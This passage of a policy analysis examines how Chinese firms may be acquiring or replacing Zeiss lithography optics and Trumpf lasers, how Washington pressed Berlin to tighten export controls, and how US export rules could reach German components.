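A Chinese firm may have taken the lens out of a used ASML scanner. Zeiss's statement that it "sells only to ASML" would still be true, because Zeiss sold the lens to ASML, which sold it on inside a scanner. Or somebody may have diverted a spare lens held by ASML or a chipmaker. Zeiss itself may also have supplied the lens years ago, or supplied optics for some other purpose, which Yuliangsheng then adapted. The statement covers only present sales, so it doesn't rule this out. Finally, Zeiss or an intermediary acting for it may have secretly sold a new lens, in which case the statement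 would be false.

Zeiss and ASML presumably know which lens went into which scanner, so they could use the serial number to trace the lens to its first owner, which would resolve most of the uncertainty. Without the number, a mixture of worn, older models would suggest salvage, while a batch of identical new lenses would suggest a supplier. German customs data could show whether a lens of this kind had left Germany for anywhere other than an ASML site. The sources could also be wrong about the lens, for example by mistaking a Chinese copy for the original, but an engineer who examined it could probably tell.

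The lenses were most likely salvaged, since China has a large stock of suitable ones. TrendForce notes in an earlier article on the same company that Chinese chipmakers make their most advanced processors on ASML's DUV machines, most of which they acquired before the controls or bought second-hand from other countries. A secret sale is much less likely because Zeiss would risk losing ASML, its only lithography customer and the owner of a quarter of its chip-optics business, over a handful of lenses.

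If the lens did come from a scanner already in China, BAFA could not have blocked its resale, because a resale between Chinese firms is not an export from the EU. The EU list also did not cover lenses for immersion scanners until November 2025.

Salvage is a poor basis for an industry, though. A firm that takes the lens from a working ASML scanner to build a Chinese one loses the better machine. This makes sense for a prototype, or if the ASML scanner is already broken, but it does not increase the number of wafers China can print, and it can continue only as long as the supply of discarded scanners lasts.

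The production plans are therefore a rough test of how well Chinese lens makers are doing. Yuliangsheng intends to build 12 machines by the end of 2026, according to the Financial Times. The Straits Times gives lower figures, about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and names a different company, the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna. The two reports may well describe the same effort, since Aishengna shares an address with Yuliangsheng and has absorbed teams from it and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's longest-established scanner maker. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion machines by the end of July. Finding 20 more donor lenses in a year would be harder than finding five, so if Aishengna meets its 2027 target, either it has a working Chinese lens or somebody is supplying foreign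 ones in quantity.

Huawei is funding an alternative. Its investment arm, Habo, and another fund it backs have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a precision-optics maker that the crystal producer Castech spun off in 2022. Castech has named both ASML and Huawei as customers. Habo has also invested in Beijing RSLaser, which makes the ultraviolet lasers that DUV scanners use as light sources. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate that market. DUV scanners do not use Trumpf's EUV drive laser.

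Chinese scanners are still far behind ASML's. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* cites a UBS estimate that Chinese lithography is roughly where ASML was around 2004, when immersion was new. SMIC is reportedly testing a 28-nanometre-class scanner and exposing layers several times to make 7-nanometre-class chips, although TrendForce writes that the tests so far involve simpler chips. James compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130. The ASML figure must leave out most of its older models, since the company sold 327 lithography systems in 2025.

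Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor business, doubts that better DUV machines would change much. He expects China to stay at 7 nanometres commercially without EUV. He argues in Sohail (2026), *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise*, that China could reach 5 nanometres, but only with low yields and large subsidies. Beijing has shown that it will pay such subsidies.

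### The American allegation of June 2026

In June 2026, Howard Lutnick told ASML that a complete EUV system could be operating in China, a claim that went well beyond used parts. Unnamed senior officials also accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment. According to NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026), they claimed to have evidence that ASML may not have acted in good faith. Gore-Langton reports that they refused to show Bloomberg any evidence, saying the information was sensitive.

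ASML denied both accusations. It said it had never sent China an EUV machine or any "component, module or equipment specially designed" for one. It added that an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so nobody could easily move one, let alone run it, without ASML's knowledge. The Dutch foreign ministry did not comment on the specific claim but said that all listed equipment, components and technology need a licence and that it enforces the rules very strictly, according to trend.at's *ASML weist US-Bedenken über Chip-Anlage für China zurück* (2026).

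ASML's denial is convincing on the complete machine, and nobody has produced evidence against it. The denial is narrower on parts. It covers only what ASML itself shipped, so it does not exclude resale by a chipmaker in a third country or a sale by one of ASML's suppliers. "Specially designed" is also a term from export law, and it would leave out general-purpose parts that fit both DUV and EUV scanners. The denial could therefore be true even if some EUV components are in Shenzhen. Reuters's account suggests that some are, since the graduates there are dismantling components from EUV machines as well as DUV ones.

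American officials may have had in mind the Shenzhen prototype, an EUV machine that former ASML engineers built in China, partly from ASML components. In an intelligence report, it could look much like an ASML machine. This is a guess, but it would explain why the officials were so sure and ASML so indignant. None of the accounts of the allegation mentions Zeiss or Trumpf. Exporting an EUV mirror or drive laser directly from Germany to China would have required a BAFA licence, and no public evidence suggests that either firm shipped such a part, with or without a licence.

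### Chinese mirrors

CIOMP has worked on EUV optics for decades. In 2017 it completed a state project in which it built a two-mirror projection system and printed lines 32 nanometres wide. It reported a total error in the light wave of less than 0.75 nanometres. This is good enough for a sharp image under the rule that the error should not exceed one fourteenth of the wavelength, here 0.96 nanometres.

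A production scanner needs six projection mirrors, because two cannot give a sharp image over a large enough area. Six mirrors of the same quality, with independent errors, would give:

$$0.75\ \text{nm} \times \sqrt{\frac{6}{2}} \approx 1.3\ \text{nm}$$

This is too much, so the 2017 mirrors would have had to be about a quarter more accurate just to meet that rule, and Zeiss does far better. The 2017 mirrors would also have had to be much larger. CIOMP has had nine years to improve, but Reuters's sources gave no measurements for the mirrors in the Shenzhen prototype, so nobody outside the project can say how much of the gap remains.

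Coatings are a different problem, because the layers in a mirror suit light arriving at one particular angle, but in a scanner the light reaches some mirrors over a range of angles. Varying the thickness of the layers can widen the range, but it lowers reflectivity. *Design and fabrication of robust broadband extreme ultraviolet multilayers* (2018) describes molybdenum-silicon mirrors designed for every angle from 0 to 16 degrees. They reflected 45% to 55% of light at 13.5 nanometres, compared with about 70% for the best mirrors at a single angle. Their measured reflectivity also differed from the design because the layers did not come out exactly as planned. Replacing just two mirrors of 70% reflectivity with two of 50% would roughly halve the light on the wafer.

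A good university laboratory can achieve results like these, and it needs only one good sample. The Shenzhen team needs a matched set of large mirrors, and China would need hundreds more sets to build an industry. The measuring machines, which nobody sells, are probably the biggest obstacle.

In March 2025, CIOMP advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, plus research grants of up to 4 million yuan and 1 million yuan in personal subsidies.

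### Chinese drive lasers

Chinese researchers have published much more about light sources. They know the carbon dioxide method, and some in Changchun have studied how to amplify short pulses and isolate the amplifiers from stray light, a problem Trumpf solved more than a decade ago. But no laser they are known to have built comes close to the 40 kilowatts of Trumpf's. The best-known Chinese work instead uses solid-state lasers, which a large Chinese industry already makes.

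Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, leads a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the team fired a laser with a wavelength of 1 micrometre at a solid tin target. On the Chinese business site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the team turned 3.42% of the laser energy into usable EUV light, more than half the figure for commercial sources.

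This is a strong result for a wavelength at which the plasma reabsorbs so much of its own EUV light. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* notes that near-infrared lasers like these have in practice reached less than 30% of the conversion efficiency that theory predicts. The Shanghai team has also tried hitting the tin with one wavelength and then another after an adjustable delay (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Characteristics of extreme ultraviolet emissions*).

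If 3.42% of the laser light is converted to EUV, a laser that turns about 5% of its electricity into light would match the overall efficiency of a carbon dioxide system. Many solid-state lasers exceed 5%, so efficiency is not the obstacle for China.

The solid target is a bigger reason for caution. Nearly all of a laser beam hits a slab of tin, whereas a droplet 30 micrometres wide catches only part of it. *Characterization of angularly resolved EUV emission from 2-μm-wavelength laser-driven Sn plasmas* reports that conversion efficiency closely followed the share of laser energy that the tin absorbed, and that the largest targets gave the best results, though its laser had twice the wavelength of the Shanghai team's. Testing on a slab therefore favours a high efficiency. A slab is also impractical in a scanner, because each pulse digs a crater and sprays tin at the mirrors. The Shanghai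 team would have to get a similar result from droplets, tens of thousands of times a second.

China is furthest behind in average power. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up that grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype light source in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the prototype produces more than 15 watts of EUV light and that 90% of its components are Chinese. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, citing the company's product page, adds that a source of this type has a 1,000-watt drive laser and has run continuously for more than 100 hours.

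ASML's current scanners use around 500 watts of EUV light, over thirty times as much. To produce that at the same efficiency, Langdao would need a bigger laser:

$$\frac{500\ \text{W}}{15\ \text{W}} \times 1\ \text{kW} \approx 33\ \text{kW}$$

That is close to the power of Trumpf's laser. Langdao has in effect built the parts around the laser first and left the laser itself, the German contribution, for later. It expects to need another three to five years before it can sell the source.

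Another method makes the plasma with an electric discharge, which avoids the need for the big laser. Asia Times names Zhao Yongpeng of the Harbin Institute of Technology as the leader of a second Chinese light-source team and writes that it uses solid-state lasers, but Zhao is better known for discharge sources. ASML's early research machines also used discharge sources, but the industry gave them up for production because electrodes close to the plasma wear out and are hard to cool at high power.

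China thus has several possible ways around Trumpf's laser, but all of them end at a set of mirrors.

### How far behind China is

In September 2026, Bloomberg asked Rohmund about a forecast that China would need 15 years to develop its own EUV machine. He called it a "reasonable estimate" and said that Chinese progress was hard to measure, according to the Korean news report *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"* (Kwon, 2026). Other estimates seem to differ widely, mostly because they refer to different events.

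| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters's sources | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | The same | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | A commercial EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Korean specialists | A viable Chinese EUV machine | Not within the next decade |
| Rohmund | China's own EUV machine | About 2041 |

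China could make a working chip in 2030 and not have a competitive scanner until 2041, because a laboratory can make a few chips on a machine that is slow and often broken, while a factory needs one that prints well over 100 wafers an hour. The table omits Christophe Fouquet's estimate of 10 to 15 years, from Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*, because it measures how far Chinese chipmakers will trail Western ones without EUV.

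Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, covers Langdao's prototype and cites two Korean specialists. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China publicises such machines partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects have to show results and attract more money. Both explanations are plausible for a trade-show exhibit, but they don't fit the Shenzhen project, which its managers went to great lengths to hide.

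Rohmund has a business interest in giving a long estimate, which reassures Zeiss's customers and makes new controls look unnecessary. A Chinese EUV machine would threaten his business, and so would tighter controls on DUV exports, which he told Bloomberg would only speed up Chinese innovation. But he also knows better than almost anybody how hard the mirrors are to make.

ASML's history gives a rough check. It built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercially available EUV chips followed 18 years later, in 2019. If the Shenzhen machine of early 2025 is at a similar stage and develops at the same pace, China would have commercially available chips in about 2043, close to Rohmund's date. Progress could well be faster, since China is not starting from zero now that commercial EUV exists, as Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters. If that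 halved the time, the date would be about 2034. But ASML could order its mirrors from Zeiss throughout those 18 years, while the Shenzhen team has to learn to make them, so the late 2030s seem more likely than the early 2030s.

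## What Washington asked of Berlin

Chinese scanner makers lag furthest behind in optics, where a German firm leads the world, so the United States has an obvious reason to want tighter German controls. American officials asked for them at least once, in early 2024. News reports tend to call any such contact "pressure", which could mean anything from a remark at a meeting to a crate held at the airport. It is more useful to separate four degrees of influence:

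- a request made, when American officials ask Berlin to restrict something;
- a request answered, when Berlin agrees, refuses or puts off the decision;
- a rule changed, when German exporters need a licence they did not need before;
- a shipment stopped, when goods that would have left Germany stay there.

A changed rule or a stopped shipment counts as American influence only if Berlin would have acted differently without the request. This is hard to establish because German officials had their own worries about China. Nobody has reported that Germany stopped a shipment of lithography parts at Washington's request, so the table covers only the other three degrees.

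| Episode | Did Washington ask Berlin? | Berlin's answer | Did a German rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners for China, 2018–2020 | No known request | None | No |
| Chip chemicals, 2023 | German officials denied any pressure | None | No |
| Zeiss parts, spring 2024 | Yes | Neither yes nor no | Not in response, as far as is known |
| German national list, July 2024 | No known request for these items | None | Yes, but not for lithography parts |
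| EU list, November 2025 | No known request | None | Yes, for the better immersion lenses |

### The EUV campaign of 2018 to 2020

The first Trump administration raised its objections to EUV sales with the Dutch government, which let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019. *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* names Zeiss and Trumpf as suppliers of the machine but mentions no approach to Berlin, and none is publicly known.

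Berlin had little to do. The Dutch refusal to allow exports of the scanner to China also kept out its German parts. Annex I already covered EUV mirrors and drive lasers sold separately, and no Chinese firm had a machine that could use them.

American aims were also more modest then. Tordoir and Meyers (2024) write in *Can the EU hold back the great tech decoupling?* that Washington used to tolerate Chinese progress in chipmaking as long as China stayed several generations behind. President Biden dropped that approach and tried to hold China back as far as possible. Blocking one type of machine was enough for the earlier aim, but the new one gave American officials a reason to look at the firms that make the parts.

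The lack of any reported request is only weak evidence that Washington never made one. Reuters's account of the 2018 White House meeting appeared only in January 2020. Governments also refuse to confirm such conversations. In 2022, Dutch members of parliament asked whether Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, had requested a ban on DUV exports at a meeting on 1 June. The foreign trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied that the talk was confidential, according to the Dutch official publications site Officiële bekendmakingen. A private request to Berlin in 2018 could also have gone unreported. Still, it seems more likely that Washington didn't ask, since it could get what it wanted from the Dutch government.

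### Chip chemicals in 2023

Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Chancellor Olaf Scholz's government was in early talks about limiting exports of chipmaking chemicals to China (Taipei Times, 2023). The main German suppliers are Merck KGaA and BASF. The limits would be part of a package of measures meant to cut China off from goods and services for making advanced chips. One person familiar with the talks said the quickest route would be Germany's national dual-use list, because international lists and treaties would take too long.

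Officials in Berlin said Washington had applied no pressure, and spoke of a strong desire to work together and close ranks on China. Their denial is plausible, even though governments do not like to appear to take instructions. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, had already told his officials to look for ways to reduce Germany's dependence on China, and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict exports of DUV scanners the month before. German officials could therefore have come up with the idea of restricting chemical exports themselves.

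The same report said Germany had no advanced chipmaking technologies, which overlooks Zeiss and Trumpf. Less than a year later, Washington wanted to restrain Zeiss.

The chemicals plan led to no publicly known action, and as of March 2024 Scholz had still not taken a position. A cut-off would have hurt China quickly, because factories use up chemicals, whereas a lens keeps working for years. It would also have hit many harmless factories, because both simple and advanced chips need BASF's chemicals, as Tordoir and Meyers point out.

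The customs delays Suess MicroTec faced in autumn 2023 are the closest known case to a stopped shipment, but nobody reported that an American request caused them.

### The request about Zeiss

In March 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration wanted Germany and South Korea to join its arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands on chip equipment. The South China Morning Post's *US calls for Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan to tighten chip curbs* reports that American officials were looking for gaps in the controls because Huawei had recently surprised them with a phone chip that SMIC had made despite the restrictions. They found that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still carry out some repairs in China and that spare parts were still reaching Chinese factories.

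The sources said the United States wanted Germany to get Zeiss to "pull back" from shipping optical components to China. Dutch officials also hoped Germany would join. The Americans were pushing for an agreement before the G7 summit in June. Habeck, whose ministry oversees BAFA, was visiting the United States that week and was due to meet the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

In the second week of April, American officials, including Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, travelled to the Netherlands and asked the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The Dutch replied that it was too early for new measures. The delegation then went to Berlin to discuss similar curbs. Bloomberg News' *US Faces Pushback on More China Chip Curbs as Election Nears* (2024) reports that officials in the chancellery neither supported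 the proposal nor rejected it outright, and pointed to Scholz's upcoming trip to China.

Scholz left that weekend and was due to meet President Xi Jinping on the Tuesday, with the chip curbs expected to be high on the agenda. His business delegation included Karl Lamprecht, the chief executive of Zeiss. Zeiss is a large German exporter to China, so Lamprecht would be a natural guest on such a trip, and his presence was not necessarily a snub to Washington. But the trip made it very awkward for Scholz to agree to Washington's request that week, because he would have had to tell Xi that Germany was about to restrict a company whose head he had brought with him.

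The trip explains a delay of only a few days, though, and Germany has given no clearer answer in public since. It had not announced that it had joined the arrangement by the June summit. On the scale of influence, the episode reaches the stage of an answer, which was that Germany would wait.

The Dutch and the Japanese were also stalling, partly to see how the existing limits worked and partly because of the American election in November. Donald Trump led Joe Biden in the swing states in Bloomberg News's March poll, and a concession to one administration might have gained them nothing with the next. But the Netherlands and Japan already had national controls on advanced chip equipment, while Germany was still putting off its first.

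Most of this account rests on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. In Reuters' *US urges allies to tighten China’s access to chip technology, Bloomberg reports*, a separate source confirmed that Washington was pressing the Dutch over ASML's repairs, but not the part about Zeiss. The German Marshall Fund's *Watching China in Europe* (2024), a newsletter that draws on its author's conversations with officials and executives, offers some further support. It describes American, Dutch and Japanese visitors urging Berlin to join, with Zeiss as the main target. A Zeiss spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company was in contact with ASML and officials, and declined to say more. The request therefore seems well established, though its exact terms remain uncertain.

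### What Zeiss was supposed to stop

Bloomberg's sources did not specify which components Zeiss was sending to China. They were probably not EUV mirrors, because BAFA could already refuse to license their export and China had no commercial EUV scanners that would need spare parts.

Spare optics for ASML's DUV scanners are more likely. Chinese factories had hundreds of these machines, and spare parts were one of the gaps that worried American officials. Zeiss also sells its own equipment to chipmakers. The German Marshall Fund mentions products for finding defects in wafer production and suggests that SMIC might want them.

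Tordoir and Meyers describe a third possibility, which concerns future sales more than existing ones. ASML has about 5,000 direct suppliers, many of which make specialised parts that it cannot readily buy elsewhere. China cannot rebuild the whole network at once, so a Chinese toolmaker could try to buy from the same suppliers while it learned to make the parts itself. They give SMIC as an example, but a scanner maker such as SMEE would fit better. Zeiss has since said that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If that was already true in 2024, Zeiss would have lost no existing business by promising not to supply Chinese toolmakers.

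In April 2024, the EU list did not yet cover lenses for immersion scanners. To restrict them by law, Berlin would have had to add them to its national list or use the Dutch list to restrict individual sales. It could also have asked Zeiss to hold back, and the phrase "pull back" would fit such an informal arrangement. Zeiss would have had good reason to agree because it depends heavily on ASML. No evidence shows that it did, but outsiders would have no licence refusal or new regulation to find if the promise was informal.

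### The arguments on each side

The American case starts with which technologies a government can control. The United States is strongest in chip design and design software, which are hard to stop at a border. Machines and optics are easier to track, but allied firms make many of the most important ones. Tordoir and Meyers write that Washington could have imposed its own rules on those firms, but feared they would design American technology out of their products. It therefore preferred that Berlin act.

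The Dutch had a commercial reason to want the same controls from Germany. They had already restricted ASML's sales, and German parts in a Chinese scanner would have helped a competitor take ASML's place. A German rule would also have made it harder for Beijing to single out the Netherlands for political pressure.

Against this, Germany had a lot of trade to lose. Tordoir and Meyers give these figures for 2022–23:

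| Company | Total sales | Sales to China | China's share | Share of workforce in China (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiss | €10.1 billion | €1.9 billion | 19% | 15% |
| Trumpf | €5.4 billion | €0.6 billion | 11% | 9% |

These figures cover the whole groups. Zeiss makes measuring machines in Shanghai and lenses, some of them medical, in Guangzhou, while Trumpf makes laser and bending machines in China. Very little of this relates to lithography. Restricting lithography optics would probably have cost Zeiss almost nothing directly, since it supplies them to ASML. The danger was that Beijing would punish the rest of its business or other German companies.

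China had responded to earlier chip controls by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Germany imports most of its supply of both, mainly from China. But Tordoir and Meyers call this a mild response. The German Marshall Fund notes that Beijing had not retaliated against the Netherlands for restricting ASML, although Xi had warned Mark Rutte in March 2024 against cutting supply chains. The Dutch experience suggests that Germany could have restricted exports of a few lenses without much harm. It is weaker evidence about the wider package that Washington wanted, which included stopping repairs to machines that Chinese customers had already paid for.

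German officials also had grounds to doubt that the requests would end there. European experts complained to the German Marshall Fund that Washington's "small yard" of sensitive technologies was growing to the size of a football field. Tordoir and Meyers suspect that the interest in chemicals was partly about protecting Western makers of cheap chips from Chinese competition. According to a memo on American policy from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), the EU treats export controls mainly as a form of arms control, while the United States also uses them to keep as large a technological lead over China as it can. An American official could therefore want to restrict a lens because it would help China catch up, even if a German official who accepts the European view saw no military risk in it.

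The Americans thought the Germans were complacent about their own industry. According to the German Marshall Fund, one US official showed a visiting German business delegation a picture of a huge Chinese car-carrying ship and said the German car industry had about a 50% chance of disappearing within a decade. The delegation reacted badly. The official's argument supports tariffs on cars more than it supports export controls on lenses.

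### The national list of July 2024

Three months after the delegation's visit, Germany did tighten its rules. The amendment took effect on 23 July 2024 and added eight groups of goods to the national control list:

- quantum computers and their components;
- cooling systems for quantum research;
- very low-noise signal amplifiers;
- chips that work at temperatures near absolute zero;
- equipment for testing wafers at such temperatures;
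- some dry-etching machines, which cut patterns into a wafer with gas or plasma;
- scanning electron microscopes designed to image chips;
- know-how for gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest processors.

Most entries apply to every destination outside the EU except close partners. Noerr's *Germany expands export controls on emerging technologies* (2024) lists these as Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rules therefore cover exports to Taiwan and South Korea as well as China. The German government expected only a few dozen licence applications a year.

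The list contains no scanners, lithography optics, drive lasers or chip chemicals. It may still affect Zeiss, which makes scanning electron microscopes. These microscopes help engineers copy the design of a finished chip but do not help a scanner print one.

Germany left Zeiss's lenses off its revised national control list, which suggests that the revision was not meant to meet Washington's request, despite the timing. If Scholz's government had wanted to meet the request, this was the obvious chance, because officials had identified the national list as the quickest instrument a year earlier. Germany could have copied the definition of the relevant scanners and their specially designed components that the Dutch had already published. Deliveries to ASML would not have suffered, because the ordinance's exemption for goods processed elsewhere in the EU would have covered them. RespectUs' *Aussenwirtschaftsverordnung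 (AWV)* (2024) gives the exemption in English.

Coordination among allies explains the contents much better. The clearest sign is the entry for electron microscopes, which sets seven conditions. The microscope must, for example, position its stage to better than 30 nanometres, save images of more than 200 million pixels and use an accelerating voltage above 21 kilovolts. A British order of 2024, *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, sets the same seven conditions and figures. Two governments are unlikely to have chosen 21 kilovolts independently, so they must have worked from a common text, although the British version exempts microscopes built to accept standard wafer carriers and the German one does not.

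Germany put these items on a national list because Wassenaar was deadlocked. DGAP writes that the EU's own list could not be adapted at the time either, so governments that agreed on new controls had to adopt them individually. The German law firm Oppenhoff (2024) describes Germany as joining the Netherlands and other EU states that already had national controls on emerging technologies. The German government promised to seek a Wassenaar listing so that German firms would compete on equal terms, and noted that several member states planned to use the same numbering system for their national lists. In its official reasons, the government cites the military uses of quantum computers and artificial intelligence and does not mention China or the United States.

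This does not exclude American influence, because the United States took part in the coordination and may well have led it. In September 2024, the US Department of Commerce adopted controls on many of the same items and eased licensing for countries with equivalent rules, which gave allies an incentive to match them. The request about Zeiss was a different kind of influence, because it concerned a measure aimed at one famous German company and one country. Berlin avoided that measure but accepted a list that several allies were adopting together and that affected few German companies.

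Many of the quantum items moved to the EU list in 2025, as Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* describes. The same update added the lenses for the better immersion scanners, twenty months after Bloomberg reported Washington's request about Zeiss. This was the first rule change that clearly covered something Washington had wanted from Germany. It came about through the Netherlands, which had adopted scanner controls in 2023 under American pressure, some of which were then added to the EU list.

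### The Merz government

In opposition, the Christian Democrats attacked Scholz for indecision over China. Shortly before the February 2025 election, they complained of a "structural disunity" in his government in a parliamentary question, printed in the Bundestag's *Stand der Umsetzung der China-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2025). They pointed out that the government had let the Chinese state shipping company Cosco buy into a Hamburg container terminal against the advice of six ministries. Their leader, Friedrich Merz, became chancellor that May.

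His government has been no more specific about lithography in public. In October 2025, members of the far-right AfD asked whether it was considering special export controls on critical semiconductor technologies to keep them from flowing abroad. The government replied, in the Bundestag's *Bedeutung der Halbleiterindustrie für Deutschlands wirtschaftliche und sicherheitspolitische Souveränität* (2025), that such technologies are already subject to controls and that Germany helps update the lists continually, through international groups and with other EU states. It neither announced nor ruled out a German measure. The reply is dated 22 October, less than four weeks before new EU controls on immersion lenses took effect.

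Elsewhere in the same reply, the government counts precision optics for EUV lithography among Germany's strengths. It says it wants to build on capabilities essential to global chip production, partly to improve Germany's geopolitical bargaining power, but does not say with whom Germany would bargain. This aim gives Berlin a reason to keep Zeiss's knowledge out of China, because Germany would lose its leverage if China learned to make the mirrors. It also gives Berlin a reason not to promise Washington anything in advance. German law already provides for deciding each licence separately, which serves both purposes.

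The government's tone on China hardened in 2026. Merz visited Beijing in February, and in August his government told parliament that elements of systemic rivalry were becoming more prominent in relations with China. The Bundestag's *Stand des De-Riskings von China und des Ausbaus einer zukunftsfähigen Kooperation* (2026) cites China's support for Russia's war and its use of economic coercion. The government said it was continuing Scholz's 2023 strategy of reducing risky dependencies and supported a new expert commission to review economic ties with China that affect security. It also said Germany could defend its interests towards China only together with its European partners, which suggests it would rather tighten controls through the EU list than alone.

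Trade figures in the same document show that German exports to China fell by 9.7% in 2025, so German companies had less to lose there than in 2024. But Germany imported €170.6 billion of goods from China that year, and China had begun to restrict exports of rare earths and magnets. A government worried about retaliation in 2024 therefore had more cause to worry two years later.

No new American request to Berlin about Zeiss or Trumpf has become public under Merz. Howard Lutnick took his June 2026 allegation to ASML's executives, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. By then, members of Congress had proposed the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls before American law applied to their companies.

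## How US law could reach German parts directly

American officials do not strictly need Germany's agreement to control what Zeiss and Trumpf sell to China. The US Department of Commerce administers the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to everything inside the United States, to American goods wherever they are, and to some foreign goods that contain American parts or are made with American technology. If a Trumpf laser were one of those foreign goods, Trumpf would need an American licence as well as one from BAFA to send it from Ditzingen to Shanghai, so either government could stop the shipment.

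US officials cannot stop a shipment at a German airport, but Trumpf would comply with US export rules because the Commerce Department can fine it, prosecute its managers and cut it off from American suppliers. Trumpf and Zeiss also do a lot of business in the United States, which gives both firms another reason to comply.

### Two ways to claim a foreign product

The *de minimis* rule looks at what a product contains. A foreign-made item bound for China comes under US law if controlled American content makes up more than a quarter of its value:

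$$\frac{\text{value of controlled US content}}{\text{price of the finished item}} > 25\%$$

"Controlled" content means American parts that would need a licence to go to China on their own, so American screws do not count. The first Trump administration's audit found that ASML's EUV scanner was below the threshold for such content. The Commerce Department has since lowered that threshold to zero for some goods, so a single controlled part is enough for US law to apply.

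The Foreign Direct Product Rule looks at how somebody made the product. It has several versions, each with its own list of goods, technologies and buyers. Depending on the version, a foreign-made item can fall under US law in these ways:

- its maker used listed American technology or software directly to produce it;
- its maker used an essential machine that is itself a product of such technology;
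- it contains a part that somebody made in either of those ways.

In 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, from producing chips for Huawei. TSMC's factories were in Taiwan, but they used American machines.

The last item on the list has the widest reach because of chips. Nearly every chip factory uses some American equipment, and most chip designers use American software, so the Commerce Department presumes that any chip is a product of American technology. A German machine with a German microcontroller can therefore fall under US law.

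### A mirror and a laser under the two rules

A bare EUV mirror contains very little that could be American. The coating is about a third of a micrometre of molybdenum and silicon. The blank might be American, since the US firm Corning makes a suitable low-expansion glass, but an uncoated blank probably needs no licence by itself and so would not count as controlled content. The *de minimis* rule would then not cover the mirror, even with the threshold at zero.

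US law is more likely to reach the mirrors through Zeiss's production process. American national laboratories did much of the early work on EUV coatings and on measuring mirrors, and US law would cover the mirrors if Zeiss still relied directly on listed know-how from that time. But published know-how does not count, and Zeiss has had about 25 years to develop its own. It also built its largest measuring instrument itself. Some other essential machine in Oberkochen could be a product of listed American technology, but outsiders cannot check.

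Zeiss mounts the mirrors in projection optics that also include motors and sensors to keep the mirrors aligned. Their electronics probably contain at least one chip, so the presumption about chips could bring the complete optics, but not a spare mirror, under US law.

The drive laser certainly contains chips, because it needs electronics to time its pulses. It may also contain controlled American parts. II-VI, the American company that supplies diamond optics for the EUV machine, specialises in components for carbon dioxide lasers. Trumpf's EUV sales are very roughly €15 million per scanner, so American content would have to exceed about €3.75 million to pass the 25% threshold. A few diamond windows cost far less than that. With a threshold of zero, a single controlled window would exceed it.

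| Test | Bare EUV mirror | Complete projection optics | Drive laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25% controlled US content | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Any controlled US content | Probably not | Possibly | Quite likely |
| Made with listed US technology or machines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Contains a chip | No | Almost certainly | Yes |

Each version of the rule covers only certain goods, so passing one of these tests is not enough. Both the EU and the United States list the laser under 6A005 because of its power, but the newer American rules for chip equipment cover items in group 3B. To apply those rules to the laser, the Commerce Department would have to treat it as a specially designed component of a scanner. That reading is reasonable, but Trumpf could contest it.

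### The exemption of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, the Biden administration issued two new direct product rules for chip equipment. One covers advanced equipment, including EUV and the better immersion scanners, sent to China from anywhere in the world. The other covers a wider range of equipment for particular Chinese companies that the Commerce Department had marked on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need permission to receive American goods. Both rules use the presumption about chips. The department also set the *de minimis* threshold at zero for such equipment if it contains an American chip.

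The licence requirements did not apply to equipment shipped from more than thirty listed countries, which included Germany, the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. The exemption depends on where the goods are shipped from, not who made them, so a German firm that supplied a Chinese customer from a warehouse in Singapore could not rely on it. Despite the exemption, the older 25% threshold still applies to Germany, as does a long-standing version of the direct product rule for listed goods made directly with sensitive American technology.

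The Commerce Department wrote the exemption for countries that had adequate export controls or that it expected to adopt them. It had already offered the Dutch government a similar arrangement. In October 2023 it set the threshold at zero for ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i scanners unless the exporting country put them on its own control list. The Dutch did so a year later and regained control of licensing. Germany received its exemption without any scanner controls of its own beyond the EU list. The department can remove a country from the exemption without consulting its government, because the exemption is part of a US regulation.

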